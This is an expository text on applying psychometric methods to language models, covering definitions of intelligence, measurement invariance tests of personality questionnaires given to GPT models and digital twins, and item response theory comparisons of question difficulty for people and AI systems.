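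GPT-4's misreading of Lott's pictures was a problem of this kind. Describing the puzzles in words makes other processes matter more. A tester who wants to measure reasoning has to show that the systems don't differ much in any of these other processes, or measure them separately. Psychologists check for part of this problem with formal tests of measurement invariance. Such invariance is a minimum requirement for comparing the trait levels of people and language models.

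### Intelligence and achievement

The calculator, the person with the answer key and the 960-line program all succeed on tasks that someone prepared them for. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, exclude such cases by defining human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. A test task is novel if the test-taker has had no exposure to it and, ideally, doesn't know what types of question to expect. Gignac and Szodorai classify success that comes from training on a task as achievement or expertise. In April 2024 they concluded that the evidence supported artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence.

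The distinction identifies the problem with scores that come from preparation, but it is difficult to apply to a system trained on a large part of the internet. Such a system has almost certainly seen matrix puzzles, and probably explanations of how to solve them, as have many people who take IQ tests online. Under the strict standard, hardly any common type of test is novel for a language model, so these tests could not show either that the model is intelligent or that it isn't.

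Novelty is also a matter of degree. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Under this definition, testers should allow for differences in experience when comparing test-takers, rather than discard the result. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of intelligence. They also consider novelty a more precise criterion than generalisation, which they say is not always easy to identify. But novelty is no easier to identify when the training data runs to trillions of words and the developer keeps the data secret.

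Another difficulty is that people bring a brain shaped by evolution to whatever they learn, while a language model usually starts out as a set of random numbers. Everything it can do, including any reasoning, comes from training. If abilities gained through training counted only as achievement, no language model could be intelligent, whatever it did. A fairer criterion is whether what it learned also works on problems unlike those in its training data.

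Human intelligence tests don't fully meet the standard either. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the meaning of "ambiguous". The question may be new to the test-taker, but anyone who knows the answer has almost certainly seen or heard the word before. Many IQ tests include vocabulary because, among people who grew up in similar circumstances, how many words someone has learned is a good sign of how easily they learn. A language model's vocabulary depends on its training data and doesn't indicate how easily the model learns.

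The 2024 verdict on AI systems also needs updating, because scores on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles have risen sharply since then. The puzzle format is still familiar to the systems, so these results don't meet Gignac and Szodorai's strict standard. But if the puzzles have stayed private, recall of particular puzzles can't explain the rise.

### Experiments on training and weights

Researchers would have to change an ability and see whether the score changes with it to test the causal definition directly, and they can rarely do that with people. Cronbach and Meehl mention an exception. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that the mazes were therefore a better measure of the ability to plan.

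Such experiments are possible with a language model. A researcher with access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can alter some of them, give the test, restore them and give the test again. Unlike any two patients, the altered and restored models are identical apart from the change.

Researchers can also vary the training. They could train two small language models on the same text, except that one never sees a matrix puzzle or a discussion of one. If both then score equally well on matrix puzzles, exposure doesn't explain the scores. Following Gulliksen's distinction about coaching, researchers could also train a copy of a system on thousands of matrix puzzles and then give it other reasoning problems. If it improves only on the puzzles, a high score on them can come from practice without better reasoning.

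To test the process itself, the researcher could find the parts of the network that a system relies on when it reasons about unrelated problems, and switch them off. If the puzzles measure reasoning, the puzzle score should fall while the system's recall of facts stays about the same. The right parts are hard to find. If the researcher uses the puzzles to identify them, the argument is circular, and if switching them off damages many abilities, a lower puzzle score is weak evidence that the puzzles measure reasoning. Outsiders can't do this with commercial systems whose weights are secret, and retraining a leading system to check a test would be extremely expensive.

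These experiments also show only what happens within one system when something about it changes, while Borsboom and colleagues' definition concerns differences between test-takers. Practice can raise a person's score, but that doesn't mean practice explains why one person outscores another. Similarly, two language models might both solve the puzzles by reasoning, yet one might score higher only because it reads images better. To find out whether reasoning explains the difference in scores, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on several systems and check whether those with higher scores are also better at the reasoning itself.

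## Measurement invariance: whether answers reflect the trait in the same way

Psychologists often need to know whether a test developed for one group of people also works for another, such as speakers of a different language. They check the test for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Since 2023, several researchers have tried this check on language models, almost always with personality questionnaires.

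### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined the property for a set of item scores $X$, a trait $W$ and a characteristic $V$ that divides test-takers into groups, such as sex or age. The test is measurement invariant if

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

for all values of the three, where $F$ is the distribution of scores. If we already know someone's trait level, knowing the group as well doesn't change which answers we should expect. The groups can still have different average scores, but only because they have different levels of the trait.

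Meredith starts from a "parent population" in which the test is an appropriate measure of the trait, and forms the groups by selecting from it. People and language models are unlikely to belong to one such population. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that giving a language model a personality test already assumes that it has a personality as psychologists define it for humans.

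Invariance across one set of groups doesn't guarantee invariance across a finer one. Answers to a test may reflect a trait in the same way for men and women, but not across age groups within each sex. Likewise, a test that worked the same way for people and one developer's language models could fail for another developer's models.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers rarely compare whole distributions. They usually compare the parts of the linear equation from factor analysis:

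$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

The constant $\alpha_i$, called the intercept, is the expected score when the trait $\xi$ is zero, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the trait. The intercepts, the loadings and the amount of noise can all differ between groups, so psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which includes the ones above it:

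| Level | What is the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which latent variable | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The amount of noise | The spread and precision of the scores as well |

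Without configural invariance, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, the items may measure different constructs in the two groups.

Researchers usually test invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which items belong to which factor and fit the equations to both groups at once. They then refit the equations with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, and then with the intercepts forced to be equal as well. If an added restriction makes the fit noticeably worse, invariance fails at that level. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers often treat a drop of more than .01 as a failure.

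Even among people, tests often meet only some of the requirements for measurement invariance. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several questionnaires. Forcing the loadings to be equal changed the CFI, a measure of model fit, by at most .007, but forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by .023 to .061. The researchers therefore compared correlations across the samples and advised caution about differences in averages.

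Psychologists disagree about whether the strict level is necessary. According to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, most studies skip it because unequal noise doesn't affect conclusions about average trait levels. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for comparing constructs across groups. It matters when someone uses the scores to select individuals because, as Meredith notes, if scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified people from the two groups have different chances of selection. With language models, strict invariance can fail simply because the tester averages several runs, which removes much of the noise.

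Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that comparing the average scores of people and language models requires at least scalar invariance. For answers on a scale such as 1 to 5, the usual equivalent is threshold invariance, which concerns the trait levels at which test-takers move from one option to the next.

### A gap in scores without a gap in the trait

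Suppose that two groups have the same average level of a trait, which we set at 0, and the same standard deviation, which we set at 1. They take a test of four items. Every item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8 in both groups, except that the fourth item's intercept is 3.5 in group B. The noise averages out, so the average total scores are

$$\text{A: } 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, \qquad \text{B: } 3 + 3 + 3 + 3.5 = 12.5$$

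Someone who assumed invariance would conclude that group B has more of the trait. The total rises by $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ points for each standard deviation of the trait, so the 0.5-point gap would look like a difference of $0.5/3.2$, or about 0.16 standard deviations, which is 2.3 points on an IQ scale.

Data from group B alone can't reveal the mistake. Adding a constant to an item doesn't change its correlations with the other items, so coefficient alpha and the loadings stay the same. A multi-group analysis can reveal it, because the difference between the groups on the fourth item doesn't match the differences on the other three. But if all four intercepts were 0.5 higher in group B, a multi-group analysis wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the data would look exactly as if group B had $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ standard deviations more of the trait.

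A test can pass the scalar check and still favour one group. This is a particular risk with language models, because an advantage can affect every item at once. If a tester describes matrix puzzles in words, and each description reveals about the same amount of the rule, the model's advantage will look like better reasoning.

Unequal loadings, by contrast, can make an item favour one group among people with a high level of the trait and the other group among people with a low level. If an item has an intercept of 3 in both groups but a loading of 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, someone one standard deviation above the average on the trait has an expected score of 3.8 in group A and 3.4 in group B. For someone one standard deviation below the average, the expected scores are 2.2 and 2.6.

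Meredith's own example shows that ability tests can fail these checks within a fairly uniform group of people. He analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old and mostly well educated, in long-running studies at Berkeley. The equations fitted fully only when he allowed some intercepts and noise levels to differ between the sexes. The general knowledge test was one of those with different intercepts, and Meredith put the difference down almost entirely to the men's longer education. A language model's training data could similarly raise its scores on some items above what its general ability would predict.

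### Personality tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

The first checks on language models used systems from 2023 and early 2024 that are now obsolete. The results are mainly of historical interest, but they show what can go wrong.

Most of the studies used questionnaires for the Big Five, a widely used set of personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness (or open-mindedness). These questionnaires include reverse-worded items. For example, the extraversion scale may include an item about being introverted, so an extravert should agree with some items on the scale and disagree with others.

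Sühr, Samadi and colleagues compared three language models with 1,015,342 people who took a 50-item questionnaire online. They reversed the scores on the reverse-worded items, so that 5 always meant more of the trait, and subtracted the average for these items from the average for the rest. The difference is near zero for a person who answers consistently and $5 - 1 = 4$ for someone who strongly agrees with everything. The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which was extremely unusual for a person, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people.

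Average scores can hide this tendency. On a scale with equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded items, a test-taker who gives the same answer every time scores exactly 3. Sühr and colleagues noted in their 2026 paper that human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A human-looking average is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a human-like personality.

For the factor analysis, the 2023 study used the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Without special instructions, the language models gave almost the same answers every time, even at higher temperatures. The researchers therefore asked each model to answer as 100 personas, which were short descriptions of fictional people, such as a vegan with a marketing job who did yoga every day. In human data, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the three models' answers showed this pattern.

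Fit statistics mostly confirmed this. The researchers treated a CFI of .95 as acceptable. With equations that divide each trait into three narrower ones, the CFI was .90 for people and at most .61 for any language model. But with a simpler set of equations, it was .78 for GPT-4 and .79 for people. GPT-4's coefficient alpha, a measure of reliability, was .90 or more, compared with .87 for people, but the researchers point out that alpha means little when the measurement model doesn't fit.

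The 2026 paper illustrates the problem with a single item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. In 100 runs of GPT-4 without personas, at a temperature of 1, it was 0.25. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait explains:

$$0.60^2 = 0.36, \qquad 0.25^2 \approx 0.06$$

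Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The researchers dropped 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave each of them the same answer in every run, and a loading can't be calculated for an item whose answers never vary.

The gap is too large to result from having only 100 runs, but it is hard to interpret as a difference in loadings. The analysis found five dimensions in GPT-4's answers and labelled each with the trait whose items loaded on it most. If GPT-4's answers don't fall into the five human groups, the dimension labelled "open-mindedness" may not reflect that trait, and comparing its loadings with people's makes little sense.

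### Factors that follow the wording

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) adds evidence about what the factors in such data might be. The researchers gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK, and gave the same questionnaires about 400 times to each of three OpenAI systems. They used the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility, and a 42-item questionnaire that measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

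Much of the planned analysis was impossible. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in all 401 runs. The answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to the dark-trait items had too little in common for factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor equations gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4.

The researchers then derived factors from the answers instead of specifying them in advance. The factors in the human data largely matched the theory. For both GPT systems, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whatever trait they were about, so the strongest pattern in the answers followed the direction of the wording. To check whether their choice of temperatures was responsible, the researchers collected another 401 responses from each system at each of ten temperatures, and again found no sensible structure.

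GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for cruelty and honesty probably don't measure those traits in the human sense. Runs that scored higher on sadistic cruelty and on rage over thwarted entitlement also tended to score higher on honesty-humility, with correlations of about .4. Among people, these correlations were between −.33 and −.57. The average scores alone could have raised safety concerns, because the model scored higher than people on both cruelty and rage.

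*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that we can't expect language models to pass these checks, because human samples often fail them too. The fit in the human sample was indeed poor, with a CFI of only .75 on the HEXACO-60, but the researchers could still recognise the human factors, while the GPT factors mixed unrelated traits. When a questionnaire fails the scalar test across groups of people, researchers usually stop comparing those groups' averages. If language models fail as well, that is a reason to apply the same rule to them.

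The researchers in these studies didn't formally test the loadings or intercepts, because multi-group analysis requires the measurement model to fit each group first, and it didn't fit the language models. They found only that configural invariance probably doesn't hold.

### Language models that imitate individual people

More recent systems do better when they have a lot of information about the real person they are imitating. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered hundreds of questions. They gave four language models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, varying amounts of information about each person and asked the models to fill in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as that person would.

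The study tested invariance with networks instead of latent variables. Each item is a point in the network, and a line connects two items whose answers remain related after controlling for all the others. Configural invariance means that the items form the same clusters for people and for the AI imitations of them. Metric invariance means that each item is connected to its cluster equally strongly in both groups.

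Gemma reproduced the five expected clusters in all seven conditions, even when given only a person's demographic details. The other three language models did so in four, three and one of the conditions. Most of the remaining comparisons showed partial configural invariance: the clusters matched after the researchers removed some items or allowed a cluster to split. But no comparison between people and the models' imitations of them reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. Giving the models more information about a person made the predicted answers more accurate but did not produce metric invariance.

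In another dataset, of 702 people's answers to a 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had different loadings, so Zhang and Ma called the result partial metric invariance. The human answers didn't form five clean clusters, so the standard of comparison was less clear.

Zhang and Ma didn't test whether intercepts (scalar invariance) or noise (strict invariance) match between people and their imitations, so their study can't justify comparing the two groups' average scores. They left out these tests because the imitations' answers vary less than people's, which they expected to make both tests fail almost automatically. They may be right, but that is a reason to avoid comparing averages, since the comparison depends on the intercepts.

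Simulated respondents can also look good when researchers compare them only with each other. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and simulated women. The CFI was .954 at the configural level, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal intercepts, a pattern also common in human questionnaire data. This result is evidence that the language model answered similarly in both roles, but not that either group resembles people.

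### What counts as a test-taker

All of these studies need a sample of test-takers, but they define a test-taker differently. In Peereboom and colleagues' study, each run of a language model is a test-taker. In others, each persona or imitation of a real person is one. The test-taker could also be the language model as a whole, so that 400 runs of GPT-4 would be one test-taker sitting the test 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on treating a language model as a population, because no test can be validated on a single individual.

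The choice matters because the Big Five describe how people differ from one another. Suppose that a language model does have a fixed level of extraversion, $\xi$, and that the questionnaire measures it perfectly well. The answer to item $i$ in run $r$ is then

$$X_{ir} = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Only the noise changes from one run to the next. Factor analysis works from the covariances between items, which measure how far the answers to two items rise and fall together. If the noise on different items is unrelated among people, the covariances for two items are

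$$\text{across people: } \lambda_i \lambda_j \operatorname{Var}(\xi), \qquad \text{across runs: } \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j)$$

The loadings don't appear in the expression for runs, so an analysis of runs would fail to find extraversion even in a system that had it. It would find whatever else varied, such as a tendency to agree more in some runs than in others, which could produce a factor made up of reverse-worded items. Peereboom and colleagues reply that honesty should still correlate negatively with the dark traits even if a language model is one individual. But this is true only if something like those traits varies between runs.

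A weaker version of the problem affects the GPT-4 loading of 0.25. A standardised loading depends on how much the test-takers differ in the trait, as well as on the item. If the item worked in GPT-4 as it does in people, with the same amount of noise, but the runs differed only about a third as much in open-mindedness as people do, the loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25. Meredith's definition allows groups to vary by different amounts, so the lower loading alone doesn't show that invariance fails.

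The way the test is given may also create patterns in the runs. The GPT-4 experiment kept earlier answers in the prompt, so a random choice on one item could influence later answers. The same could happen in Peereboom and colleagues' study, which put all the items into a single prompt. People remember their earlier answers too, but for a language model at a fixed setting, these chance influences could account for most of the differences between runs.

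Personas create larger differences, but these come from the descriptions. A few sentences about yoga and a marketing job give little information about how neurotic someone is, so a language model has to guess, and we have no particular reason to expect its guesses to follow the human pattern. With richer descriptions, as in Zhang and Ma's study, a good match to the human pattern shows that the language model has learned how traits go together in people. An actor who can play 100 characters convincingly has shown the same kind of knowledge, and we wouldn't treat the performances as a measurement of the actor's own personality.

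Treating each language model as one test-taker fits the theory best, because the question is then how systems differ from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) did this with 300 new items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 systems answered every item 30 times. Contreras weighted the runs so that each system counted once, which made the effective sample size 25. Lin warns against counting repeated runs as independent test-takers, which makes results look far more certain than they are.

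Contreras found five factors in 240 of the items, and almost identical ones when analysing only the 25 systems' average answers. None of the factors correlated significantly with a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons. So language models' answers can have a stable structure when the items suit them and the systems are treated as the test-takers. However, 25 systems is a small sample for 240 items, and the detailed equations fitted the data poorly.

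Answers can also have a stable structure without being accurate. Contreras had 151 people rate how the same systems responded to ordinary requests. The systems' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with these ratings. The correlation was .40 for wordiness but −.14 for caution, even though the raters agreed more about caution than about any other trait. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average system, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

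Differences between runs of one system are mostly unsuitable for testing a theory about differences between people. But the studies that used them still undermine the common practice of giving questionnaires to language models and reporting human-like traits without showing that the answers reflect those traits in the same way people's answers do. Peereboom and colleagues looked for such evidence, as did Sühr and colleagues in two papers, and neither group found it. The claims of human-like traits are therefore unsupported, but these findings don't show that language models have no stable traits, or that no test could measure them.

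### Ability tests

Nearly all published invariance tests on language models cover personality and attitudes. No study appears to have compared people and language models on an ability test by checking the factor pattern, loadings and intercepts in turn. Claims that a language model reasons at a human level therefore lack even the kind of evidence that researchers have collected for extraversion, where the results were poor.

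The closest study, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), compared people's answers with those of language-model personas on items about using computers and mobile devices. The personas scored much higher on average and differed less from one another. Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest possible answer to every computer item, but none of the matching personas did. But relative to the other items, scanning for malware was far harder for the personas than for people. The researchers used item response theory, which is also the usual way to look for differential item functioning on right-or-wrong questions.

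A full invariance test of the matrix puzzles would be hard to run. It needs a large sample in which each language model should count as one test-taker, but many models are closely related. The puzzles must also be neither too easy nor too hard. If every model solves a puzzle, the answers don't vary and the puzzle has no loading, like the 18 personality items that GPT-4 always answered the same way. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a similar problem with simulated students. Nearly all of them get the easy questions right, so the difficulty estimates for those questions are unreliable.

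The best systems already score near the top of ordinary IQ tests, so they would contribute little to such an analysis. Researchers could add older and smaller systems, which make more mistakes, but these may fail for reasons that no longer apply to the newest systems, such as misreading the pictures.

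## Item response theory: whether the same questions are hard for people and for AI

Testers mark most ability questions right (1) or wrong (0). The linear equation from factor analysis suits such answers poorly because it can predict scores below 0 or above 1. Item response theory replaces it with an equation for the probability of a right answer. The theory places test-takers and questions on one scale, so researchers can check whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for language models.

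In the two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty (the ability that gives an even chance of success) and $a$ is its discrimination (how steeply the chance rises around that point). Analysts usually set the average of $\theta$ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in the group whose answers they used, so on a scale fitted to a norm group, a $\theta$ of 1 corresponds to an IQ of 115.

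The one-parameter model gives all items the same discrimination, so they differ only in difficulty. The closely related Rasch model sets the discrimination, $a$, to 1. Ability and difficulty are then measured in logits, and raising ability or lowering difficulty by one logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. For multiple-choice tests, some analysts add a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly.

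### One right answer out of two

Suppose that a test has two items, both with $a = 1.5$. The easy one has a difficulty of −1 and the hard one a difficulty of +1. A test-taker with $\theta = 0$ has a probability of 0.82 of passing the easy item and 0.18 of passing the hard one. The theory assumes that the answers are independent once ability is fixed, so we can multiply the probabilities:

| Easy item | Hard item | Probability |
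|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.67 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.15 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.03 |

The first and last patterns both contain one right answer, and they lead to the same ability estimate. The analyst looks for the value of $\theta$ that makes the observed answers most probable. de Ayala, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Person Locations*, describes how a computer does this, by adjusting $\theta$ until the slope of the log-likelihood curve is zero. If all items have the same discrimination, that slope is

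$$a\left(\text{number right} - \sum_i P_i(\theta)\right)$$

so the best estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. It doesn't matter which items the test-taker got right. In the example, the expected number is $0.82 + 0.18 = 1$ when $\theta = 0$, so both patterns give an estimate of 0.

The reversed pattern would be unusual at any level of ability. The first pattern is about 20 times as probable as the reversed one ($e^{a(b_2 - b_1)} = e^3 \approx 20$). Ability cancels out of this ratio, so it is the same for a beginner and an expert.

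If the items differ in discrimination, the estimate does depend on which ones the test-taker passed. Suppose the easy item has $a = 0.5$ instead. Passing only the easy item now gives an estimate of about −0.2, and passing only the hard one gives about 1.7. The estimates differ only because items that separate test-takers better get more weight. Each estimate is still a single number, which doesn't show that passing only the hard item is strange.

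### Person fit

A single odd answer could be luck, so this example uses a longer test, with ten easy items, ten hard ones and the same parameters as in the first example. One test-taker passes eight easy items and two hard ones, and another passes two easy items and eight hard ones. Both have ten right answers and an estimated ability of 0, but the first set of answers is about 66 million times as probable as the second.

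Psychologists use the term person fit for how well someone's answers agree with the measurement model, given the person's estimated ability. One common statistic compares the actual errors of prediction with their expected size:

$$\frac{\sum_i (X_i - P_i)^2}{\sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)}$$

Here $X_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value should be near 1. A value far above 1 means the answers are more erratic than the equations predict, and a value far below 1 means they are less erratic. The value is 1.1 for the first test-taker and 3.6 for the second.

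The second test-taker's ability estimate isn't much use. It implies an 82% success rate on further easy items, but this test-taker passed only 20% of the easy items in the test. If the test-taker were a person, a psychologist might suspect copying or carelessness. With a language model, the easy items could be pictures that it misreads, and the hard ones could be questions about facts that appear often in its training data.

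Strugatski and Alexandron have worked on using response patterns to tell AI answers from students' answers. This can work only if an AI system's pattern differs from that of students with the same total score, so any success is also evidence that equal scores don't mean the same thing for a student and an AI system. But an ordinary pattern doesn't show that the scores are comparable, because a language model that had memorised the answers could still produce one if the easier questions are also the ones that appear most often online.

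### Differential item functioning

Person fit concerns one test-taker's answers to many items, whereas differential item functioning concerns how a single item works in different groups. An item has it if test-takers from two groups have different chances of passing despite having the same ability. In the equation, the item's $b$ or $a$ differs between the groups, much as an intercept or a loading can differ when measurement invariance fails.

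Suppose an item has a difficulty of −1 for people and +1 for language models, with $a = 1.5$ for both. At an ability of 0, people pass it 82% of the time and language models 18% of the time. If a second item has the opposite difficulties, both groups average one right answer out of two. Comparing average totals would suggest that the groups are alike, even though on each item one group succeeds more than four times as often as the other.

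Analysts look for such items by matching test-takers from the two groups on ability, often by total score, and comparing how the matched test-takers do on each item. This works well if only a few items are faulty, but if many are, the total scores used for matching are misleading.

### How far the difficulties agree

If no item functioned differently for people and language models, and the items discriminated equally well in both, the difficulties from the two groups would correlate perfectly, apart from sampling error. A lower correlation can be turned into a rough size for the mismatch. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and correlate at $r$, the gap between an item's two difficulties has a standard deviation of

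$$\sqrt{2 - 2r}$$

If standardized item difficulties for people and for language models correlate at $r = .5$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, so an item's difficulty for people typically differs from its difficulty for language models by as much as items differ from one another. At a discrimination of $a = 1.5$, language models would often pass a question closer to 18% or 82% of the time when people of the same ability pass it half the time.

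Published correlations are around this level or lower. *RIDE* (2025) compared the accuracy of language models on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education site. The rank correlation was −.52, so language models tended to fail more often on problems rated harder for people. Difficulties estimated by applying item response theory to the answers of 35 language models agreed with the ratings about as well, so using raw error rates doesn't explain the weak result. But the ratings are based on how hard problems seem to people who know the subject, not on counts of how many people failed. Imperfect ratings would lower the correlation even if people and language models struggled with the same problems.

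*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 language models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, it compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. The correlations were highest on a set of intermediate-level reading questions, where they ranged from .32 to .56. Neither a model's size nor its family made a clear difference.

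In a second analysis, Säuberli and colleagues used the published item parameters of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American school assessment. Some correlations had the wrong sign, meaning that the language models were more confident of the correct answer on questions that were harder for people. These results are less certain because they come from smaller sets of questions. The method may also understate the agreement. A language model's confidence in an option isn't the same kind of quantity as the share of people who choose it, and a model can be almost certain of every answer while people's answers vary widely. A low correlation could also mean only that the test was too easy for the language model, which made too few mistakes to rank the questions by difficulty.

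A correlation also misses some kinds of disagreement, so *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* compares question difficulties for simulated and human students in four ways. A rank correlation measures how well the order of the questions agrees, and an ordinary correlation measures how closely the two sets of difficulties follow a straight line. The other two measures are the average difference between the sets and the typical size of the errors. If every question were two logits easier for the simulated students, both correlations would be perfect, but the other two measures would show the difference.

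Agreement on difficulty wouldn't be enough either, because items could still differ between people and AI in discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong test takers from weak ones. A question can be hard because it requires good reasoning, in which case able students pass it more often, or because its wording is confusing, in which case they may do no better than weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested language models against published human discrimination values for reading comprehension questions and found the models a poor guide to which questions separate better readers from worse ones.

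### Language-model answers on a human scale

Correlations give only an overall impression. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (September 2026), the study of computer and mobile-device skills, Song and Hong checked individual items against a scale fixed with human data. The 14 questions come from a South Korean survey and have four answer options, from "not at all" to "very much". They estimated the questions' difficulties from the answers of 6,245 adults, using a version of the Rasch model for rating scales. They then kept the difficulties fixed and scored the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave when playing 1,300 fictional Koreans, matched to the population by age, sex, education and region.

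The researchers calculated the same kind of fit statistic for each item, summing over test-takers instead of items. It ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 in the human data but was between 0.45 and 0.68 for 12 of the 14 items in the language model's data, so the model's answers were much more predictable than people's. When the researchers ran 200 of the personas three times, the answers varied only about a third as much as the human scale implied.

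The other two items, both about scanning for malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78. When Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties from the language model's answers, these items were 1.8 logits harder, relative to the rest, than they were for people. A difference of 1.8 logits divides the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers by about six. On a right-or-wrong test, it would lower a 50% chance of success to 14%.

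People and the language model agreed that malware scanning was the hardest task, so these items would pass a test based on rank correlation. Coefficient alpha doesn't reveal the problem either, since it was .94 for the language model and .97 for people on the computer questions.

The study has limited relevance to ability tests. Its questions cover self-reported ability, and the answers show how one language model portrays Koreans, not what the model itself can do. Song and Hong do cite an earlier study, by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), that applied the same approach to algebra questions. With question difficulties fixed at their human values, the language models' abilities varied less than people's.

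Together, these studies support modest agreement between which questions are hard for people and which are hard for language models. More language models tend to fail mathematics problems that people rate as harder, perhaps because longer solutions give anyone more chances to make mistakes. Language models can give test makers some help with a first guess at which questions will be hard. Scoring people and language models on one ability scale requires much closer agreement, because each question that is unusually easy or hard for language models raises or lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. Noise in the ratings and the ceiling on easy tests probably explain part of the shortfall in agreement, but they are a less convincing explanation for correlations with the wrong sign.

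### Scales for AI systems alone

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the test only to AI systems. They can then use item response theory to compare the systems with one another without assuming anything about how hard the questions are for people.

One reason to apply item response theory to AI is to test systems with fewer questions. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can contain thousands. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, fitted a Rasch model to language models' answers and used the estimated difficulties for adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses the most informative next question for each system. On one dataset, the estimated abilities correlated .99 with plain average scores and ranked the systems identically. The rankings had to match, because a Rasch estimate of ability depends only on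 the number of right answers when every system answers the same questions. The match is therefore not independent evidence that the abilities are real. The advantage of the Rasch model is that systems can answer different questions and still get comparable scores.

Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, cut three long benchmarks to about 60 questions each, roughly the length of a human intelligence test. In HellaSwag, the model must identify the most sensible continuation of a description. In Winogrande, it must identify what an ambiguous word refers to. GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems. The short versions had reliabilities between .96 and .99 in data from 591 language models, higher than the .92 for Koch and colleagues' matrix puzzles. Scores on the short versions correlated about .90 with scores on the full benchmarks, and were slightly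 more closely related to model size than the full-benchmark scores were.

The reliabilities are high, but they depend on the group as well as the questions. The 591 language models probably range from very weak to much stronger, and almost any set of questions will consistently separate systems that different. The same questions would be less reliable in a group of similar systems. The correlation of .90 between the short and long versions is also a little low. Both versions have reliabilities of .96 or more, so they should correlate at .96 or higher if they measure exactly the same thing. Choosing questions for their statistical properties may have changed what the tests measure, or scores may bunch up near the limits on one version but not the other.

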